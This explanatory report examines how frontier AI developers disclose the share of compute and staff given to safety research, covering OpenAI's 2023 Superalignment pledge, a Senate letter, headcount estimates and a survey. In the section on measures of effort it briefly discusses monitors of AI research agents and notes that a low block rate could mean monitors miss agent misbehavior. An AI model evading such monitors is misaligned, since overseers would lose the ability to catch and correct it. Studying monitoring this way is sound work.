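# Disclosure of safety spending by frontier AI developers: what share of computing power goes to safety research, and why companies seldom say

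## What a safety share of compute measures

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The five with the most computing power are probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Frontier developers do capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which aims to make those systems controllable, understandable or harder to misuse. Both need time on the same specialized chips, which are expensive and in short supply.

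Frontier developers say that safety is a priority, and one way to test the claim is to ask what share of their computing power goes to safety research. For years they declined to answer, but in 2026 OpenAI gave partial figures and Anthropic published a percentage. Two companies that do the same amount of safety work can still publish very different percentages, because each decides for itself what counts as safety and what total to divide by.

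### What compute is and where it goes

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. One can count it as a stock (chips in use on a given day) or as a flow (chip-hours, so that 1,000 chips running for a day make 24,000). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, counts the chips that a developer can use and that already run in data centers, giving faster chips more weight. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts all chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second each can perform in theory. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s.

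Much of a developer's compute goes to inference, which means running models to answer customers' requests. Research compute is what the company uses to develop models. Its best-known part is the final training run, which produces a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but in each case most of the money went to other work, such as experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Safety experiments are also part of this remainder. They include interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and tests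 for dangerous behavior.

Another use of compute is monitoring, which means running automated checks on what models and agents do, such as a classifier that screens requests for signs of misuse. Monitoring is an operating cost, not research. Some chips also sit idle, as spares or in racks that have not yet started work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for verifying a slowdown in AI development, puts idle chips in their own category. It also separates customer traffic that a developer later trains on, because that traffic both serves customers and improves models.

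A company's supply of computing power is more or less fixed at any given moment. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, according to Epoch AI, so a team planning a large experiment can't just buy capacity for it and has to get an allocation from the company. There is little public evidence on how companies decide these allocations. Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, has described a continuing internal competition in which more compute for research leaves less for products. A reader who quoted him in a comment at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, disagreed, writing that each research team gets a budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips almost fully busy. On either account, a safety experiment takes compute from a product or another team's research, so the share that goes to safety can be a sign of a company's priorities.

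### The fraction and its two halves

The safety share is a fraction:

safety share = compute counted as safety work ÷ a stated total

A safety share divides the compute used for safety by a larger total, and neither quantity has a standard definition. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, of which 52 go to serving customers, 8 to monitoring and 40 to research. Of the 40 research units, 2.4 go to safety research and 4 to dual-purpose work, which advances both safety and capability. The other 33.6 go to capability research. A year earlier, the developer had 25 units in total.

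| Counted as safety work | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (2.4) | All compute (100) | 2.4% |
| Safety research (2.4) | Research compute (40) | 6% |
| Safety research and dual-purpose work (6.4) | Research compute (40) | 16% |
| Safety research, dual-purpose work and monitoring (14.4) | All compute (100) | 14.4% |
| Safety research (2.4) | All compute a year earlier (25) | 9.6% |

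The company could publish any of these figures without telling a lie, and nothing about its work differs from one row to the next.

Dual-purpose work affects the shares of research compute most and is the hardest to classify. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Dean and Larsen count all work with any capability benefit as capability research. Anthropic used a narrower exclusion for its own figure, counting compute as capability work where it advanced both aims equally, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A project that mostly serves safety but helps capability a little would presumably count as capability research under Dean and Larsen's rule and as safety research under Anthropic's.

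A company that checks every action of its agents is doing safety work, and readers may want to know how much compute this monitoring takes. But the amount tends to grow with the number of users and agents, so a share that includes monitoring can rise in a year when safety research shrinks. Monitoring also fits only one of the denominators. If the invented developer divided its 14.4 units by research compute, it would get 36 percent, which is meaningless because the 8 units of monitoring are not part of the 40 units of research compute. Security, such as protecting a model's files from theft, could also be counted in the numerator. It probably costs more in salaries than in chip time, and the example leaves it out.

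Whether to divide by research compute or all compute depends on the question. Research compute suits a comparison between safety and capability research. All compute also reflects the company's commercial choices. If the invented developer rented 50 more units to serve new customers, its safety share of all compute would fall from 2.4 to 1.6 percent, even though safety research had as much compute as before. The safety share of research compute would stay at 6 percent. Multiplying that share by research's portion of all compute gives the safety share of all compute. Before the developer rented the extra units, this was 6 percent of 40 percent, or 2.4 percent.

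Measuring safety compute against a total from a past date makes the share look larger when compute is growing fast, as it is at frontier developers. OpenAI's data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of those two years. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent used a total of this kind, the compute the company had secured by then.

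Press reports can blur both the numerator and the denominator of a safety share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) put safety work at 6 percent of research compute, and at 12 percent for the part of the research that AI agents carried out. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg that 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". That wording changes the numerator from research to monitoring, and the denominator from research compute to what sounds like all compute.

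### What outsiders know of the totals

Outsiders can estimate the denominators, within wide margins. Epoch AI gives these figures for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's part |
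| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's part |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its known data centers |

The evidence is uneven. For OpenAI, a second method based on reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the estimate from electrical power. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on what a competitor told its own investors. DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that also use the same kinds of chips for advertising and, in Google's case, a cloud business. Epoch AI says DeepMind may use between a third and two-thirds of Google's total.

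Even "all compute" is open to interpretation. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and whether the chips they use for this are counted could shift the estimates for the two developers by around 10 to 25 percent. There is a case for leaving these chips out, since a developer cannot move them to any research if it does not control them.

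For some companies, compute spending can also be roughly divided between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. This estimate is based on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and on an assumption about how many years OpenAI spread part of the cost over. By 2025, the split was about even, according to reported figures.

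Epoch AI has also broken down the total expenses of three companies. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion (42 percent) on research compute and $2.7 billion (28 percent) on inference, with the rest going to staff and other costs. At MiniMax, research compute made up 45 percent of expenses and inference 12 percent in the first three quarters of that year. At Z.ai, research compute made up 59 percent and inference 3 percent in the first half. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from share prospectuses. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them "somewhat speculative". They may soon be obsolete, since Anthropic has now filed its own prospectus with the US securities regulator (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

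Outside estimates of computing power don't separate safety research from capability research. Epoch AI works from power capacity, chip sales, cloud bills and company accounts, and these records don't show whether an hour of chip time went to interpretability or to a capability experiment. Telling them apart requires knowing who ran the job and why, and that information is held inside the company. An outsider can therefore make a fair guess at a company's total computing power, but not at how much of it goes to safety research.

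Even a small share of a frontier developer's compute can support safety research on a scale that few organizations outside the industry could match. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's research compute in 2025 at roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents, so each percentage point would be equivalent to about 9,000 H100s. Two points would exceed the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of 2024.

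### Compute, money and staff as measures of effort

Compute is a useful measure because companies can meter it and because safety and capability teams compete for it more directly than for any other resource. But it does not capture thinking, which is most of what some safety work requires. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs. A low share may therefore reflect either the nature of the work or a low priority, and the figure alone does not show which. Chip-hours are also an imperfect guide to how much calculation gets done. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

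A safety share of spending covers more than a safety share of compute. OpenAI had about $19 billion in research and development expenses in 2025, and only about $8 billion of that was compute, so a measure of compute alone would miss more than half of the spending. But spending is harder to compare across companies, because they pay different prices for the same capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, while the leaked memo put its power capacity at the end of the year at nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that the possible reasons include cheaper chips, growth late in the year and differences in accounting. Google, which designs its own chips and pays no cloud provider's margin, may pay less than half of what others pay for a chip-hour. If so, a dollar of safety spending at DeepMind could buy twice as many experiments.

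Headcount comes closest to measuring the thinking that goes into safety research. But it counts a new hire the same as a leading scientist, and it has the dual-purpose problem when people divide their time between safety and other work. It also doesn't show whether staff have the chips to test their ideas. Headcount is becoming less informative as AI agents take over part of the research. Soni reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Staff figures leave these agents out, but compute figures include the compute they use.

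All three measure effort, which may not match results. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the agents used about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of compute, and closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task set. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. This was one task, and Anthropic ran the test itself. Still, $18,000 is about one part in 230,000 of what Anthropic is thought to have spent on research compute the year before, so a success like this would have no visible effect on a safety share, while an expensive experiment that failed would raise it.

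Measures of safety research output have weaknesses too. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis, uses an AI model to sort developers' publications by title. This counts only what companies choose to publish, and a paper in an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page. For monitoring, Anthropic reports coverage, latency and escalation rate, which are roughly how much of the agents' activity the monitors check, how quickly they check it, and how often they flag something. These figures describe the safeguard's operation better than the amount of compute it uses could. But the monitors blocked only about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions in August 2026, and a rate that low is equally consistent with well-behaved agents and with monitors that miss bad behavior.

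## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and the senators' question

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, and promised a fifth of the compute it had at the time to the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

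Sutskever and Leike argued that existing alignment methods depend on people supervising AI systems, and that these methods would stop working once the systems were much smarter than people. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a very large scale. This required a training method in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. It also required automated searches for bad behavior and for its causes inside the model, which they planned to test by deliberately training misaligned models. They gave themselves four years. The plan would need some compute for early experiments and probably far more once there was an automated researcher to run.

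### What the pledge covered

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount did not grow with the company. But "secured" is ambiguous, because a company that rents chips on long contracts can count only the chips already running or also include those a cloud provider has agreed to deliver later. OpenAI published neither total, so outsiders could not convert the percentage into a number of chips.

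The announcement also left the schedule open. The four years run to July 2027, with no interim targets. OpenAI could set aside a fifth of the chips for the whole period, or treat the 20 percent as a fixed amount of computing to use by the end. If that amount is what a fifth of the chips can do in one year, the second option requires a quarter as much compute as the first.

OpenAI and its critics later disagreed about who was to receive the compute, and the announcement contains support for both sides. In the opening paragraph, Sutskever and Leike introduced the new team and in the same sentence dedicated the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. Further down, they dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", and said they expected many teams to contribute.

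In the announcement, OpenAI also wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, bias and disinformation. It is therefore fair to read the pledge as covering several teams, but much harder to read it as covering the safety of existing products.

Many people read a shortened version of the pledge. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include later purchases. Quartz described the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Leike also shortened it, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

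### What 20 percent amounts to

These versions differ widely because OpenAI was growing so fast. Suppose the compute it had secured in July 2023 equals its capacity in the first year of the pledge, 100 units, and its capacity triples every year. A fifth of the secured compute is 20 units. The table gives the share of OpenAI's capacity that would go to the problem on four readings.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (capacity 100) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | All four years (4,000) |
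|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 units in total, all in year 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20 percent of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

OpenAI never promised the 800 units in the last row, though people who heard that it would devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety would probably picture that amount. If the pledge was for 20 units in total, OpenAI could meet it by devoting half a percent of its compute to safety over the four years. It would also have a reason to wait, since 20 units would be a fifth of its capacity in the first year and less than a hundredth in the last.

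The example simplifies in several ways. Its yearly tripling matches the growth in the electrical power of OpenAI's data centers from 2023 to 2025, which the company's finance chief reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Only forecasts are available for later years. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, roughly another tripling. Computing power has grown faster than electrical power, by about four times a year. At that rate, 5 units would be 0.08 percent of capacity in year 4, and 20 units would be 0.3 percent.

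Real capacity also grows throughout the year rather than in one annual jump. The table shows shares of all compute, so if half of the capacity went to research, every share would double when measured against research compute. The assumption about the starting amount probably matters most. If OpenAI had counted chips on order for later years as secured, the promise could have been several times larger.

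Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023. It probably had less than that running in July 2023, so a fifth of its running capacity was at most about 20,000 H100 equivalents. That is still more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, and a safety team with that much computing power for a year could have run very large experiments. But by the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough computing power to do that year's work in a little over four days using all its chips.

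### What the team received

The first public evidence of how OpenAI had treated the pledge came in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. In a series of posts on X on May 17, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in the past few months, but he gave no figure. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its members, by then about 25 people, within the company.

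Four days later, Kahn (2024) published a fuller account in Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. His sources, about six people, all told him that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. He described them only as familiar with the team's work and did not say how many had belonged to it. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both, which suggests that they were current or former employees.

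According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, and the team was repeatedly given far less than the pledge suggested. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budgets, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

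The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five of them backed Leike's account and said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and soon had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, and the sources said that the team had lost the only person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said that the problems had existed from the start. The team may have lost its compute in a power struggle if access worsened only after the board crisis, but if the shortage came first, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge.

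One source said that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team that was supposed to use the compute could not tell which of the readings in the table above applied. It did not know whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and described an approach that, in Kahn's summary, put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work on the safety of future models, which was the kind of research the pledge was for.

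Kahn's reporting is strong evidence that the team did not have access to a fifth of the July 2023 compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. If OpenAI had spread the 20 units evenly over four years, the team would have received a little over 4 of them in the first ten months, also far below 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. It would have received even less if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute late, which would have suited the research program because it needed most of its compute at the end.

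The refused requests are harder to reconcile with the pledge. If OpenAI meant to deliver the computing power late in the four-year period, it could have told the team. It had some reason to hold chips back in 2023, when they were scarcest, but it then disbanded the team in the first year, long before a late delivery would have been useful.

A more specific figure appeared in April 2026, in a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the Superalignment team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, and on the oldest hardware.

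The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* notes that the profile drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The documents included memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Amodei left OpenAI before the pledge, so his notes cannot be the source of the compute figure.

The estimate agrees with what Kahn's sources told him, but Tech Brew does not specify what total it is a share of. If it was a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, keeping that share for four years would have given the team 40 to 80 units in the example above, more than the 20 that the least demanding reading of the pledge requires. If it was a share of the July 2023 compute, the team would have used only 4 to 8 units over four years. A share counted in chips would also overstate what the team could do with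 its old hardware, because older chips are slower.

Some observers thought disbanding the team was defensible. OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research organization. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously, though he also thought critics had good reason to doubt whether safety would get enough priority in the new structure. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more influence on it than a separate group would.

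Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that some of the researchers continued similar projects on other teams. But he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI were still at the company in August 2024.

The reorganization made the pledge harder to check. While the team existed, its members could compare their compute budget with the promise, as Kahn's sources did. After May 2024 that budget no longer existed, so anyone trying to work out how much compute the problem received would have had to go through many teams' projects and decide which ones counted.

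### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

In a letter of July 22, 2024, US Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, asked Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. The first was whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, the senators wanted a description of the steps it had taken or would take, and if not, the percentage it was actually dedicating to safety research.

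The US senators asked directly for a safety share, but their phrasing made the number easy to avoid. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer to their main question was no. A company that answered yes only had to describe the steps it was taking. The senators also restated the pledge loosely, although their footnotes cite both the original announcement and Kahn's article. They left out "secured to date" and the four years, and they wrote of AI safety in general where OpenAI had written of superintelligence alignment.

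Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31, about two weeks before the deadline. He wrote that the company still stood by its promise to give AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over several years. According to Kwon, OpenAI had always meant the compute for "safety efforts happening across our company", not for a single team. Altman made the same point on X the next day, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*).

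| | 20 percent of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, opening | Compute secured to date | Not given with the pledge | "This effort", named together with the new team |
| OpenAI's announcement, later passage | Compute secured to date | The next four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
| US Senate letter | OpenAI's computing resources | Not given | Research on AI safety |
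| Kwon's reply | Computing resources OpenAI had secured, "at least" 20 percent | A multi-year period | AI safety, across the company |

The later passage of the announcement supports Kwon's claim that the pledge had never been for one team alone. OpenAI could have said this in May, when Kahn asked for comment on an article that treated the compute as the team's, but it did not respond.

The larger change in his reply is to the purpose of the compute. In 2023 it was for aligning superintelligence, and the safety of current models was additional work. In 2024 it was for AI safety, which covers both. Under the new wording, OpenAI could count compute used to make ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests or to test a model before release, and it would have done much of that work without the pledge. Kwon did present the commitment as a way to further OpenAI's safety research agenda, but "safety efforts"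 is broader than research, and OpenAI could take it to include monitoring.

This change makes the pledge much easier to keep. Under the narrowest reading, the pledge requires about half a percent of OpenAI's compute over the four years, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users might well exceed that with routine safety work on its products. OpenAI could truthfully say it had kept its promise without giving any additional compute to the problem that Sutskever and Leike had set out to solve. The published evidence does not show that this happened, but Kwon's wording is consistent with it.

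The reply was also easy to misread as promising more than OpenAI had pledged. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. A reader would take that to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had, year after year. Kwon had written of resources that OpenAI "had secured" by the previous July, but he did not add the one sentence needed to explain that the senators had described a far larger pledge than the real one.

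The people who could have supplied a figure had reason to keep quiet. Until Vox reported it in May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company, according to Kahn. Altman said he had not known of the clause and that OpenAI had never tried to use it. The senators asked about such agreements in the same letter, and Kwon promised the company would not enforce them against current or former employees, with some exceptions. Kwon's promise removed one obstacle for insiders who wanted to talk about the 20 percent pledge, but it did not require OpenAI to publish anything.

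Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much compute safety work had used, how much the Superalignment team had received before it ended, or how much OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI released partial numbers on safety compute in 2026. The pledge's four years end in July 2027. To show by then that it has kept the pledge, OpenAI would have to publish the July 2023 total, the amount safety work has used since, and the rule it used to decide what counted as safety.

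## Requests for staff numbers and outside counts

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to give any numbers (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026). Staff numbers should be easier to produce than the compute figures the senators had asked for, because every company has a payroll, even if it has never sorted its chip-hours by purpose.

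Olson then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an outside estimate. Her column appeared on March 18, 2026, and Mint, an Indian newspaper, reprinted it in full.

### The Glass.ai count

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It found 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies, including 119 at Anthropic. The companies had more than 11,000 employees by the column's estimate, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4 percent of the total. Olson did not say how many of the other 254 worked at each of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. She also gave no total for Anthropic's workforce, so readers cannot calculate what share of it works on safety.

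Glass.ai defined safety broadly to include work on aligning AI tools with human values, on security, and on keeping chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Much of this is product work rather than research. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI, given to Fortune (2024), covered only the safety of very advanced AI, so comparing the two estimates can't show whether safety staffing grew or shrank.

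The count has errors in both directions. It probably missed people whose work is mostly not public. Many researchers at these companies have the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show what they do. Glass.ai tried to include those who might be working on safety, but it could only use what they or their employers had put online. A count of full-time safety staff also leaves out anyone who splits their time between safety and other work. Olson acknowledged that the analysis probably missed relevant staff at every company.

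Other choices raised the count. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, programs that pay for reports of flaws. Bug bounty participants are mostly outsiders, so they could add to the 373 without being among the 11,000 employees. Some online profiles are also out of date and may still list people on safety teams they have left.

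The safety share also depends on which employees are included in the total. The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and office staff, who would not be expected to do safety research. If 4,000 of the employees were researchers and engineers, and all 373 safety staff were in that group, safety staff would make up about 9 percent of it.

Even with these errors, the count gives a rough bound. If safety staff made up a tenth of the four companies' employees, there would be about 1,100 of them, and Glass.ai would have missed two out of every three. That could happen if safety work is mostly invisible online, but it would be a very large error for a search meant to be generous. The count is therefore good evidence that full-time safety staff were a small minority in early 2026. It is a poor way to compare the companies, because their staff differ in how much they write about their work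 online.

Olson also described investment in safety roles as looking like "a rounding error" next to the money spent on making AI systems more powerful. The column gives no spending figures for either kind of work, however, and spending can't be worked out from a staff count. Olson's point was that companies get a great deal of publicity from the work of a few people, but two of her examples also show that a few people can do important work, which makes headcount a poor guide to results. One person was the main author of the 84-page document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. At DeepMind, a core team of about a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding research that led to a Nobel Prize.

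### How the companies replied

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that Glass.ai's estimates were too low and again declined to provide their own. xAI did not respond to her emails.

Anthropic gave the most specific reply. It said safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose "day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". Companies often say that safety is spread across teams to explain why they don't publish a number. But a company can count the people who have that day job, and Anthropic could hardly have known that 119 was materially too low without some idea of the right number.

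The replies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were harder to test. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, but did not say how large they were or when the growth began. A spokeswoman for Google DeepMind said safety had always been a top priority and "an extensive team" contributed to it across the company. Someone who spends one afternoon a month on safety contributes to it, so this description could apply to hundreds of people or to very few full-time positions.

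The three objections are some evidence, though not strong, that Glass.ai counted too few people. The companies know their own staff, but they have much more reason to correct an estimate that makes them look careless than one that makes them look good.

### The AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has asked AI companies a similar question in a standard form. Its *AI Safety Index* grades companies on their safety practices about twice a year, using public documents and an optional survey. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic came first with a C+.

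The institute emailed the survey to companies on April 20, 2026. Of its 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing, three about companies' own use of their models, and nine about safety practices and teams. Only one is about the size of the safety effort. In it, the institute asks companies with teams focused mainly on technical safety research to name each team, describe its work, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. It also asks them to count each person once, under their main team, and to separate work on the safety of current products from longer-term research.

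This definition is better than the one Glass.ai had to use because it leaves out bug bounty participants and non-technical staff and prevents double counting. If every company had answered using it, readers could have compared the companies' staff numbers.

The institute did not ask about safety budgets or compute, so the survey can't show whether companies would have refused to disclose what share of their compute goes to safety. A company could answer every question without disclosing that share.

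Five of the nine companies returned the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Five of eight companies had replied to the survey for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. The table gives the answers to the staff question from the six companies that returned at least one of the two surveys.

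| Company | December 2025 edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 20 to 30 technical staff | "10+" technical staff |
| OpenAI | Seven subteams and projects, no number | Eight subteams and projects, no number |
| Anthropic | Names of teams, no number | Names of teams, no number |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Names of teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No answer shown |
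| xAI | No answer shown | Did not return the survey |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer much smaller than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, was the only company to give a number. Its figure seems to have fallen by half or more in seven months, but the two answers cover different teams. In 2025 Z.ai counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together. Post-training is the stage that turns a newly trained model into a usable product, and much of it is dual-purpose work. In 2026 Z.ai listed only a "Safety Center" that works on the safety of current products. An answer of "10+" also sets no upper limit. Z.ai may have cut its safety staff or stopped counting people who mostly do other work.

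OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered the parts of the question about names but did not give the number. OpenAI's list included groups working on interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, oversight and control, and the automation of alignment research. Anthropic listed alignment, interpretability, safeguards, and a "frontier red team", which probes models for dangerous abilities. These lists show which problems a company has assigned people to, but a group could have three members or a hundred. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave almost the same answer in both editions, although the institute asked for numbers each time.

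Google DeepMind may have skipped the question, since the institute told companies that they could. Its answer could also have been left out by mistake, though that would have had to happen in both editions. The published table contains at least one apparent mistake. On another question, it gives an identical answer about a Google model for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The survey's design gives companies little reason to provide a number. The institute publishes all the responses in full, so it warns companies not to include confidential information. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company completed the survey, so a company can get credit for taking part without answering the staff question. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying that companies had little or no interest at first and that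 their taking part "shows that they care". However, the increased participation has so far produced very little information about staff numbers.

The institute is also not neutral. Axios notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. Another of its indicators tracks whether companies have endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Companies trying to build superintelligence are unlikely to endorse that call. Mistral, which received the lowest grade, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models for others to modify.

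These views may affect the grades, since panel members decide how much weight to give each indicator. They matter less for the staff question, where the Future of Life Institute prints what companies wrote. They could still affect which companies answer, because a company might not want to give a low number to an organization that campaigns against its plans. The institute also says it can't independently verify what companies tell it, so even Z.ai's figures are unverified.

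### Counting publications

Research papers and blog posts are easier for outsiders to count than staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, the online analysis that sorts publications by title, appeared on January 8, 2026. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index.

A program collected the title and date of each item. A language model, Gemini-Flash-3, then estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, about capabilities or about something else. The analyst rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the chance that a new publication was about safety had changed over time.

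The share of safety publications rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, where applications and experimental capabilities made up much of the output. It fell at Anthropic, and the analyst called this decline very robust and the biggest surprise in the data. The analyst concluded from it that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023.

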